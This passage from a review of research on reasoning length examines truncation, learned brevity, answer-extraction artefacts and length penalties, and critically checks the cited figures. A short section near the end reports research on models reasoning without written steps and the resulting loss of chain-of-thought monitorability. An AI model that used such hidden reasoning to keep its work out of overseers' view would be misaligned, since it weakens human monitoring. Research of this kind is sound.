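Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested both modes of Qwen3-8B under limits on the whole output. Reasoning and answer share one token budget in this set-up, so a long trace can leave no room for the answer. Every trace either finishes within the limit or does not, which gives

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished traces) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of cut-off traces)

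where F is the share of traces that finish. On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 37.4% of the traces finished, and 99.0% of those gave the right answer. Of the traces that hit the limit, 31.8% still counted as right, largely because the scoring program took the last number in the text when it found no marked answer. The total is

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

This necessarily matches the measured accuracy exactly, because all the inputs come from the same run. The formula is more useful for finding where the model loses accuracy. Here the model was almost always right when it finished, and lost most of its points on the 62.6% of traces that ran out of tokens.

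Short traces tend to come from easy problems, so the traces that finish within the limit are a favourable sample. The 99.0% therefore doesn't mean that the others would have been right with more tokens. On MATH-500 with a 2,048-token limit, only 78.7% of the finished traces were right.

Using the formula to predict accuracy at a new limit is also risky. On MATH-500, the accuracy of cut-off traces rose from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048, because a longer partial trace is more likely to already contain the answer. A prediction for 2,048 tokens based on the 17.8% figure was about 12 points off.

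### When does thinking mode overtake non-thinking mode?

With the same 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% on GSM8K in non-thinking mode. Its responses averaged 152 tokens, and 99.7% of them finished.

Non-thinking mode does some brief reasoning within those 152 tokens, and truncation hurts it too. In a trial on 200 of the problems, Nie and colleagues lowered its token limit until its responses were also cut off. Its accuracy fell from 89.0% with 256 tokens to 54.5% with 128 and 3.0% with 32. The comparison between modes is therefore mostly between short traces that finish and long traces that are cut off.

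Thinking mode catches up when enough of its traces finish. Setting its accuracy equal to N, the accuracy of non-thinking mode, and solving for F gives

F = (N − accuracy of cut-off traces) / (accuracy of finished traces − accuracy of cut-off traces)

The figures for 512 tokens give F = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. Only 37.4% of the traces had finished, so thinking mode was much less accurate than non-thinking mode. At 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished and the two modes reached about the same accuracy, but thinking mode used an average of 744 tokens per problem and non-thinking mode used 153. If N is higher than the accuracy of finished traces, the formula gives a share above 100%, so thinking mode cannot match non-thinking mode at any limit.

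The token limit at which the crossover occurs depends on the test and the model. BIG-Bench Hard, in the table below, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Nie and colleagues used five that involve no mathematics, such as working out dates and tracking objects as they change places.

| Model | Test | Token limit | Thinking (%) | Non-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 256 | 18.0 | 87.5 |
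| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 512 | 56.9 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 2,048 | 54.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K (120 problems) | 512 | 60.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 512 | 15.5 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GSM8K | 512 | 18.4 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GSM8K | 4,096 | 87.5 | 98.0 |

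On MATH-500, the crossover lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but it is hard to locate more precisely. The 2.4-point lead at 4,096 tokens is within the noise for 500 problems, and thinking mode's score at 2,048 tokens was 44.0% instead of 54.8% on another type of GPU with another random seed. The results on BIG-Bench Hard are clearer. Thinking mode led by 11 points with 2,048 tokens, which shows that long reasoning helps when the limit leaves room for it.

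Nie and colleagues also conclude that the penalty grows with model size, because the gap between the modes at 512 tokens was 36 points for the 8B model and 77 for the 27B model. But the 8B model is from the Qwen3 generation and the 27B model is from Qwen3.5, and the rest of their data suggests that generation, rather than size, explains the difference. The gap was almost the same for the 9B and 27B models within Qwen3.5 (78 and 77 points) and for the 8B and 32B models within Qwen3 (36 and 38 points), although the 32B test was small. The newer generation seems to write longer traces regardless of size. The median trace on GSM8K was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B.

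### Is a partial trace worse than no trace?

So far, truncated reasoning has lost to brief reasoning. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, compared it with no written reasoning at all. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, and measured how many tokens each model normally used. Then they imposed limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that length. In one condition the models reasoned as usual, and in another the prompt told them to give only the answer. These are some of the results on AIME problems:

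| Model | Limit (share of normal length) | Answer only (%) | Truncated reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67 | 17 |

Grok 4.1 was the exception. It scored 83% when limited to 10% of its normal tokens and 97% at 70%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero at 10%.

The test sets probably had only 30 problems each. Su and colleagues don't state the number, but the scores fit multiples of one thirtieth. DeepSeek's scores of 53% and 17% would then be 16 and 5 correct answers, a difference of about three standard errors. Smaller differences, such as Grok's 90% in one condition and 80% in another, would be only three problems.

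A limit set as a share of normal length also allows some models more tokens than others. If one model normally writes 20,000 tokens and another writes 4,000, a 30% limit leaves 6,000 tokens for the first and 1,200 for the second. Grok may write much more than it needs, so a tenth of its normal length could still be enough. The ranking of models therefore shows how they respond to losing a given fraction of their usual reasoning, and a user with a fixed token limit would need a different test.

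Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models. Their scores can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the models ran out of tokens before giving any answer, which fits the score of zero at the 10% limit well.

A test by Nie and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens about each GSM8K problem, then gave the partial trace to a non-thinking pass with its own 256-token limit. This scored 67.6%, while non-thinking mode with the same limit and no partial trace scored 87.0%. The answer had the same amount of room each time, so the partial trace seems to have lowered accuracy. The result needs repeating, however, because they report identical figures for two supposedly different set-ups in the same set of tests, one of which was meant to reserve half the tokens for the answer.

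Su and colleagues also had models reason only in code or only in comments. With a 30% limit, Gemini scored 43% with code and zero with comments. They suggest that half-finished code keeps more of its meaning than half-finished prose. But they ran the code and took its output as the answer, and having the computer do the final calculation could alone account for much of the difference.

### Truncation compared with learned brevity

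A model that has learned to be brief loses much less accuracy than one that a token limit cuts off. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, compared the two with Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks. They used reinforcement learning to train two brief versions, aiming the pressure to shorten at the tokens in which the model had least confidence.

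| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,132 | 62.4 |
| Original, cut off at 2,048 tokens | at most 2,048 | 31.9 |
| First brief version | 1,886 | 61.0 |
| Second brief version | 2,026 | 62.3 |

The cut-off lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, while training the model to use about 2,000 tokens lowered it by at most 1.4. This is the clearest sign that results from truncated models are weak evidence about models that have learned to be brief.

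The comparison still slightly favors the trained models. They averaged about 2,000 tokens but could use up to 8,192, and on AIME they averaged 2,253 and 2,532. A model with a hard limit can't save tokens on easy problems to use on hard ones. Some losses are also not visible in the average, since the first brief version fell from 92.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500.

The original model probably lost points to truncation too. Under the same 8,192-token limit, it averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME, so many of its traces must have come close to the limit or hit it. In another of the paper's comparisons, it averaged 8,728 tokens and scored 77.1%. If that comparison used the same problems, the brief versions are about 15 points below the original's best score, a much larger gap than 1.4 points.

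Truncation also explains the paper's claim that a brief version of Qwen3-8B beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 54.4% at a similar token count. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens on AIME and scored 10%. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Next-80B averaged exactly 2,048 tokens there and scored zero, so a 2,048-token limit must have cut off all their answers. The claim compares a small model that has learned to finish within the limit with large models that were cut off by it.

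Grok 4.1 Fast is an outlier in these results too. It averaged 9,361 tokens on AIME, so whatever limit Zeng and colleagues set did not hold its reasoning to 2,048 tokens. If the limits in *Broken Chains* also failed to cover all of Grok's reasoning, that alone could explain its apparent robustness.

### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

Even a very generous token limit can cut a model off before it answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open-weight models 32,000 tokens for each programming task and counted how often a model used them all on reasoning and wrote no code. This was rare on simple single-function tasks. It was common on competition problems, and it happened more than half the time for several combinations of model and benchmark.

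In most of these failures, the model got stuck in a loop. Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the traces that used up the limit contained a stretch of at least 2,000 characters in which the model repeated the same text three times or more. A higher limit wouldn't help in a loop, because the trace would never finish. But models could also reason at length without looping. Among traces that ran past 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, 99% had no such loop.

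Larger Qwen3 models ran out of tokens less often than smaller ones on every benchmark. This is further reason to doubt that truncation hurts larger models more.

Twist and colleagues then tried two ways of making the models stop in time. The gentler one was to add an instruction to the prompt, with mixed results:

- **A stated limit.** Asking for at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on most models. The best result was for OLMo3-7B, whose share of traces over 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22%.
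- **A list of things to consider.** Asking the model to think briefly about inputs, outputs and edge cases cut Qwen3-8B's failures from 21.4% to 3.6%, at similar accuracy.
- **A request to be concise.** This cost Qwen3-32B at least 17 points of accuracy, although the model had rarely run out of tokens in the first place.

The firmer method was budget forcing, also called a budgeted transition. It cut off reasoning after a set number of tokens, from zero to 28,000, and left the rest of the 32,000 for the code. At the best setting, CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points over unrestricted reasoning and used about 13,000 tokens per task instead of 20,000. Llama-R1-8B went from using roughly 300,000 tokens per correct answer to 61,000. OpenReason-7B did best with no thinking phase.

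These gains are upper bounds, because Twist and colleagues chose the best setting for each model after seeing its test scores. The best setting also varied with the task. On the harder programming problems, several models kept improving as the limit rose, while on short questions about code, the Qwen models gained little after the first few thousand tokens. Switching thinking on raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the strongest model, by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests.

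### A separate budget for the answer

Budget forcing works partly because it reserves room for the answer. Nie and colleagues take this further with a method called IRIS, which needs no training. On MATH-500 it works as follows:

1. The model tries the problem in non-thinking mode, with up to 512 tokens. If it finishes, IRIS keeps the answer.
2. Otherwise the model tries again in thinking mode, with a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.
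3. If that trace doesn't finish either, a separate non-thinking pass reads the partial trace and writes an answer, with a token budget of its own.

In the earlier formula, the third step leaves F unchanged and raises the accuracy of cut-off traces. With 2,048 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 67.2% on MATH-500, against 55.0% for the same procedure without the separate pass. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 74.0% and 71.8%. The gain was smaller because more traces finished on their own. A stronger version, which allowed more tokens for the answer and a second try when extraction failed, reached 78.8%.

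Partial traces seem to help on problems that the model can't solve briefly. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues looked at 106 problems on which non-thinking mode had used up its limit of 512 tokens and thinking mode had then used up its limit of 1,024. The model got 10.4% of them right without the separate pass and 35.8% with it. The separate pass had only 256 tokens, half of non-thinking mode's limit, so it probably relied on work in the partial trace. In the GSM8K test, the harm came mostly on problems that non-thinking mode could already solve.

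However, brief reasoning alone performed about as well as IRIS. Non-thinking mode scored 68.4% on MATH-500 with 585 tokens per problem, slightly more than the 2,048-token version of IRIS scored with 1,573. Nie and colleagues also sampled five non-thinking answers to each problem and took the most common one. This scored 76.6% with 2,685 tokens, while the stronger version of IRIS scored 78.8% with 2,645, a difference within the noise. Combining the two methods gave the best result, 83.6%. In this combination, they kept the most common answer if at least three of the five samples agreed and used IRIS otherwise. The gain suggests that several short attempts and one long attempt fail on partly different problems.

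### Training on partial traces

Developers can also train a model to cope with interruption. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, start with two copies of a model. The first copy, the teacher, stays fixed and writes a full trace and an answer. The second copy, the student, sees only the beginning of that trace, cut at a random point. Training adjusts the student so that the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens match the teacher's, by minimising

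KL(p_teacher(answer | problem, full trace) ‖ p_student(answer | problem, partial trace))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The training doesn't require correct answers to be supplied, because the student only learns to reach the teacher's answer sooner than the teacher would.

Training produced large gains at tight token limits on the type of problem it used. With 128 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.3% to 63.5%. Silvestri and Cetin then tested the GSM8K-trained model on three benchmarks it had not trained on. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and Dolci contains harder mathematics problems. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training.

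| Reasoning limit | MATH-500 (%) | Countdown (%) | Dolci (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26.0 → 39.0 | 43.9 → 44.4 | 9.9 → 13.5 |
| 512 | 45.4 → 58.8 | 60.3 → 60.8 | 11.5 → 14.8 |
| 2,048 | 80.8 → 80.6 | 76.6 → 77.2 | 17.2 → 21.6 |
| 8,192 | 91.4 → 86.2 | 84.9 → 82.9 | 34.2 → 39.3 |

The skill carried over to MATH-500 at tight token limits, but the model did worse there at loose limits, probably because training had shortened its reasoning as a side effect. The training doesn't reward short traces, yet the model's correct answers on MATH-500 used 1,216 reasoning tokens on average instead of 2,810.

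At the 8,192-token limit, the original model scored 94.5% on GSM8K and 91.4% on MATH-500, a drop of 3.1 points. The trained model scored 93.6% and 86.2%, a drop of 7.4 points. The excess drop is therefore roughly 4.3 points, about twice its standard error if the four scores are independent. A model trained on MATH problems instead scored 91.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the original, and used 1,570 tokens for its correct answers. The model trained on grade-school problems seems to have learned to stop at a point that was sometimes too early for competition problems. Dolci doesn't fit this explanation, because accuracy rose there at every limit even though the traces got shorter. Many of the original model's traces on Dolci were probably hitting the 8,192-token limit, since even its correct ones averaged 6,915 tokens.

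### How answer extraction distorts the scores

Silvestri and Cetin report an even larger effect for another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Its MATH-500 score at the 8,192-token limit rose from 56.2% to 87.8% after training on Countdown. But Zeng and colleagues measured the untrained model at 87.4% on the same benchmark with the same limit. Most likely, the untrained model often solved the problem but didn't put its answer in the format that Silvestri and Cetin's scoring program required. Training would then have taught it the format.

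A scoring program usually marks a response wrong if it can't find the answer in the text, so a shorter response can gain points just by making its answer easier to find. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) checked for this in *CAVEWOMAN*, where they asked eight models to answer in a clipped style without articles or prepositions. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Gemma-4-E4B appeared to gain 35.3 points from being brief, but the share of responses in which the program found an answer had also risen from 49% to 88%.

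This effect can be separated in the same way as truncation, because accuracy equals the share of answers the program found times the share of those that were right. Gemma scored 36.5% with full sentences, so about 74% of the answers found were right. If that figure had stayed the same while the share found rose to 88%, the score would have been about 65%, so extraction alone could account for around 29 of the 35 points.

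Poor answer extraction can also make a strong model look weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the prompt did not specify an answer format. The extraction program found an answer in only 3.7% of the responses. When asked to end with a line beginning "Answer:", the same model scored 88.2%.

Truncation experiments are particularly sensitive to scoring rules, because researchers have to decide how to score unfinished text. Nie and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's 56.9% on GSM8K would fall below 6% without their rules for recovering answers. Truncation alone can't explain a score that low, since 37.4% of the traces finished and nearly all of those were right. Most of the finished answers must have lacked the marker that the stricter rule required. In some other runs, including those with the 27B model, they gave the model up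 to 32 extra tokens to state an answer after it hit the limit. Their comparison of model sizes therefore mixes two ways of recovering answers.

As a safeguard, Adeyemi and colleagues credit brevity with improving a score only if the program found an answer in at least 95% of the unrestricted responses. Of their 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below 95%.

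## Do harder problems need longer reasoning?

Many problems seem to have a minimum number of reasoning tokens that a given model needs to solve them. This minimum differs between models and has little to do with how hard the problem looks to people. Models adjust the length of their reasoning to it only roughly, and can fail to do so on problems unlike their training data. This is a particular risk for models that reason briefly, because they have fewer tokens to spare when they underestimate a problem.

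### A threshold for each problem

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, had five models from 2024 solve mathematics problems under 31 different prompts. Some prompts asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, some for only numbers or bullet points, and others for at most a certain number of words. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and failed when it wrote fewer, whatever the style. Only 2 of the 31 prompts broke this pattern. They call such a threshold the problem's token complexity, τ, and propose that for each problem and model

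the answer is correct if and only if its length ≥ τ

Length mattered much more than style in their tests. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o scored 81% with 586 tokens per answer when asked to think step by step. It scored 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar, but 42% with 10 tokens when told to give just the answer.

The threshold rule matched about 90% to 97% of outcomes, depending on the model and benchmark. Lee, Che and Peng chose each threshold after seeing the outcomes it was meant to explain, which makes the match less impressive. If a model solved a problem under 28 of the 31 prompts and failed under the other three for reasons unrelated to length, a threshold below the shortest answer would still match 28 of the 31 outcomes, or 90%. A fairer test would fit the threshold on some prompts and use it to predict the results of others.

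If the rule is roughly right, models write far more than they need to. GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens on MATH-500 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 505 when told to be concise. If it had used exactly the threshold number of tokens on each problem it could solve and none on the rest, it would have averaged 172. No prompt is likely to achieve this, because it would require predicting each problem's threshold in advance.

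### What makes the minimum high?

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, varied the size of problems to see what determines the number of tokens a model needs. They gave five open-weight models 12 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding numbers that add up to a target. The lists had 10 to 100 items, with 32 examples of each size. For each example, the model wrote one reasoning trace of 16,000 tokens, and the researchers prompted it to continue if it stopped early. They then cut the trace off at different lengths, from 1,000 tokens upwards, and asked for an answer each time.

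Their score for a task is

LLM Complexity = 1 − average accuracy across the budgets

where the average uses a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the budget counts equally. If a model always fails below 4,000 tokens and always succeeds from there on, the score is 0.5, because going from 1,000 to 4,000 takes two of the four doublings. If it needs 8,000 tokens, the score is 0.75. However, a model that succeeds half the time at every budget also gets 0.5, even though extra tokens do nothing for it. A high score can therefore mean either that a task needs long reasoning or that the model is unreliable at any length.

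Token use had little to do with how many steps a computer program would need to solve a task. Rank correlations between worst-case running time and average output length ranged from 0.01 to 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Finding four numbers with a given sum took 1,968 tokens on average, while finding the four whose sum comes closest to a target took 10,926, although both tasks have the same worst-case running time. A likely reason is that a model can stop once it finds an exact match, but has to rule out better candidates when looking for the closest sum.

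Larger problems didn't always need more reasoning either. The score tended to rise with list length only on tasks where it was already high, and stayed about the same on tasks where it was low.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues also ranked the tasks by the length of the correct answer, by the memory an algorithm needs and by the time it takes. For each model, they looked for the weighted mix of these rankings that best matched the ranking by LLM Complexity.

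Answer length got about half the weight for every model (0.48 to 0.58). Memory got nearly all the rest for the two Nemotron models. For the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen-235B, memory got about a quarter and time about a fifth.

These weights were fitted to only 12 tasks, so they are a poor guide to which factor matters most. For Nemotron-253B, memory has the largest weight (0.51), but on its own its rank correlation with the model's scores was only 0.17, compared with 0.54 for answer length. Answer length may also matter for a reason unrelated to reasoning, which is that longer answers offer more chances for error. A single misplaced number, for example, makes a sorted list wrong.

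On 200 problems from DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty labels, the models' scores had almost no correlation with the labels (−0.11 to 0.00). GPT-4o assigned these labels using guidelines meant to approximate human judgement, although the paper calls them human-annotated. The models' scores did correlate with one another, at 0.35 to 0.68, so they probably reflect something real that the labels miss. A developer who allocates tokens by labelled difficulty could easily give extra tokens to the wrong problems.

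### Do models choose their length well?

Models adjust the length of their reasoning somewhat without being asked. Lee, Che and Peng found that GPT-4o wrote more on problems it couldn't solve without reasoning, even under prompts that set a fixed limit. When the prompt told it not to use proper grammar, the rank correlation between its answer lengths and the estimated thresholds was 0.54. TALE, which estimates a token count for each problem, did no better, at 0.51. These correlations come partly from how the thresholds are estimated, because each one is the length of an answer the model wrote for that problem. If a model writes long answers to a problem under every prompt, its estimated threshold will tend to be high too.

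In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) conclude that models write too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. They had DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each answer every GSM8K and MATH question ten times. They called a question easy for a model if all ten answers were right and hard if all ten were wrong.

There is good evidence that models waste tokens on easy questions. For more than 60% of questions, the shortest of the ten answers was correct. Training the models to prefer the shorter of two answers, regardless of correctness, cut output length by roughly 30% to 60% without a large loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter. Output length still reflected useful distinctions among easy questions. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions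 that were easy for both models and 2,833 on those that were easy only for DeepScaleR.

The evidence that models write too little on hard questions is weaker. DeepScaleR wrote 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that both models always failed and 6,646 on questions that only the other model always failed, so it wrote less on the questions that were presumably harder. The other model did the reverse, writing 6,500 tokens on the questions both always failed and 5,412 on those that only DeepScaleR always failed. It's also unclear whether the shorter answers were too short, since more tokens might not have helped on questions beyond the model's ability.

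### Does longer reasoning cause errors?

Wrong answers are often much longer than right ones. DeepScaleR's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,106 tokens and its right ones 2,460. But difficulty could explain this gap even if length did no harm. In this invented example, a model answers two problems ten times each:

| Problem | Tokens per answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 9 | 1 |
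| Hard | 5,000 | 1 | 9 |

Right answers average 1,400 tokens and wrong ones 4,600, but all answers to the same problem have the same length. The gap arises because harder problems produce longer answers and more wrong ones.

Comparing many sampled answers to the same problem removes this effect, because the difficulty is constant. Su, Healey and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, ranked them by length, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was most accurate at the fourth-shortest answer on GSM8K and the second-shortest on MATH. DeepScaleR was most accurate at the second-shortest on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH. Accuracy then fell among the longer answers, which contradicts the simple threshold rule that extra tokens never hurt.

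There are two other explanations for this fall. The first is truncation. The experiment stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, and answers that hit the limit are usually wrong. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many must have hit it. The second is that errors may make answers longer, because a model that makes an early mistake may get inconsistent results and keep writing to try to resolve them.

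A better test changes the length and measures accuracy. When Lee, Che and Peng told Llama 3.3 70B to be concise, its MMLU-Pro answers shrank from 551 tokens to 442 and its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.6%. That gain is 11 questions out of 500, which could be noise, and the other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points with the same instruction. These models wrote only a few hundred tokens per answer, so the result may not apply to traces of 10,000 tokens. The repetitive loops that Twist and colleagues found are a clearer case of useless length, but they show models failing to stop, not reasoning carefully to a wrong answer. Overall, these experiments are stronger evidence that extra reasoning is often unnecessary than that it is harmful.

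### Penalties that relax on hard problems

If hard problems need longer reasoning, a length penalty should be weaker on them. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, scaled the penalty by the solve rate, s, which is the share of the sampled answers to a problem that are correct. Their penalty applied only in a zone just before the maximum length of 16,000 tokens. If d measures how far into that zone an answer ends, from 0 to 1, then

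reward for a correct answer = 1 − s^γ · d

A larger γ relaxes the penalty faster as problems get harder, and γ = 0 gives a fixed penalty. They used γ = 1. With γ = 2, the weights for solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would be 0.81 and 0.01.

The table shows how γ = 1 affects a correct answer that ends halfway through the zone, assuming the other 19 answers to the problem end before the zone. Advantages are calculated as in GRPO.

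| Solve rate | Reward, fixed penalty | Reward, scaled penalty | Advantage, fixed penalty | Advantage, scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | +1.8 | +2.9 |

On the easy problem, training makes the long answer less likely under either penalty. On the hard problem, the long answer gets a positive advantage even with the fixed penalty, because correct answers are so rare, and scaling the penalty makes that advantage larger. If the long answer were the only correct one, though, its advantage would be the same under both penalties, because all the other rewards would be zero and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel out the size of the one remaining reward.

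This design always applied the full penalty to wrong answers, a practice that led to collapse in some of the methods described earlier. The risk is probably lower here because shortening an answer that already ends before the zone brings no further benefit.

Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model with each penalty. The cells show accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets.

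| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 (16,600) | 71.7 (11,100) | 78.3 (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8 (10,500) | 68.9 (4,500) | 69.8 (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4 (3,500) | 75.6 (1,500) | 77.3 (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4 (14,900) | 67.7 (7,000) | 70.8 (7,400) |

The scaled penalty did better on all four benchmarks, though on GPQA and MMLU-Pro it also used over a quarter more tokens. The AIME result is the most striking, but it comes from 30 problems and two training runs. On the AIME problems that the fixed-penalty model found hardest, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and the traces got longer, as intended. Some of that gain is probably luck, since these problems were chosen because the fixed-penalty model failed on them, and a second model would tend to do better on them by chance.

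The trained model also took about as many reasoning steps on AIME as the original. In correct answers, it used about 35% fewer tokens per step, so it saved tokens mainly by writing each step more concisely.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, argue that length penalties lower a model's entropy, so it stops trying the alternative approaches that hard problems require. Their method, CEEH, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy on each training question. On questions where this estimate is below average, CEEH gives the model a stronger incentive to keep its choices varied. It penalises only correct answers for length, and only when the model is doing better on that question than its running estimate.

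They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two versions of CEEH and with a uniform length penalty. The table shows the version that shortened answers most, with average tokens in brackets. AMC is another American school mathematics contest.

| Benchmark | Original | Uniform penalty | CEEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 (1,479) | 91.6 (931) | 91.3 (646) |
| MATH-500 | 91.3 (3,701) | 91.4 (2,696) | 92.1 (2,170) |
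| AMC 2023 | 86.9 (5,646) | 85.0 (4,937) | 87.3 (3,474) |
| OlympiadBench | 65.5 (7,413) | 64.8 (6,411) | 66.9 (4,383) |
| AIME 2024 | 50.6 (10,382) | 50.2 (9,517) | 53.8 (6,824) |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 (10,958) | 35.6 (10,173) | 36.3 (7,311) |

CEEH compressed easy problems more than hard ones, removing 56% of the tokens on GSM8K and 33% on AIME 2025. The uniform penalty showed an even larger gap, removing 37% and 7%, so a method can compress hard problems less without an explicit measure of difficulty. CEEH's advantage here was that it saved many more tokens on hard problems with little or no loss of accuracy. The balance between token savings and accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. Doubling it in the other version of CEEH lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.5% to 50.6%, the same as the original model's.

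### When a model misjudges an unfamiliar problem

Solve rates are available only during training. Afterward, the model has to estimate from the problem itself how much reasoning to do, and a distribution shift can make that estimate wrong.

Suppose a problem needs 1,000 tokens, and the long version of a model writes 3,000 while the brief version writes 1,200. Both succeed. Now suppose the problem changes so that it needs 2,000 tokens but looks much the same, and neither version writes more than before. The long version still succeeds and the brief one fails, which creates an excess drop in accuracy. If the change only made the problem look harder, both versions would waste tokens but still get it right. Underestimating difficulty therefore does more harm than overestimating it, and long reasoning provides some protection against underestimates.

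How often this happens depends on whether models detect the extra difficulty. On the tasks with four numbers, the models wrote over five times as much when asked for the closest sum instead of an exact one. This is encouraging, but these were well-known types of problem.

*Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested less familiar problems with a small model trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes made by one algorithm. Each maze came with a trace of A*, a standard search method, solving it. The number of operations A* needs measures the maze's difficulty exactly. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when the A* traces were longer. On mazes with a different structure, this relation disappeared.

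The model did worst on grids with no walls, which should be the easiest, solving only 5 out of 100. The shift made its traces too long, and on some grids it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. They trained the model to copy A* traces, so its traces would have the right length whenever it copied correctly. It could hardly solve any of the empty grids, so the length of its failed attempts there is weak evidence of how it responds to difficulty. A large model with broad training and reinforcement learning may well do better. Still, the experiment shows that trace length can match difficulty on familiar problems without matching it on others.

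### Stronger models need to write less

The minimum length also depends on the model. Lee, Che and Peng estimated that Claude 3.5 Haiku needed an average of 42 tokens to solve a GSM8K problem, while the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 18, although the two had similar accuracy (95% and 97%).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a maximum of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not measurements of how long the models took. The results appear in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

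Two developments seem to be behind this trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text, so it falls as pretraining improves. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same strong correlation.

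Wang and colleagues found that some changes to model architecture also help. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation for each token it writes.

Thresholds measured on models from 2024 are therefore probably too high for current ones. A trace that is too short for an older model may be more than long enough for a newer one, so developers need to measure the safe length again for each model.

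## Does brevity learned on mathematics carry over to other subjects and languages?

Models trained to be brief on mathematics usually stay brief in other subjects, and they lose little accuracy on multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. But some training methods shorten mathematics answers and lengthen those in other subjects. Several brief models also became worse at refusing harmful requests, recognising unanswerable questions or answering questions in many languages.

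Brevity and accuracy can transfer separately. A model that returns to long traces in a new subject may keep all its accuracy there, but that result doesn't show whether brief reasoning works in that subject.

### Science, general knowledge and common sense

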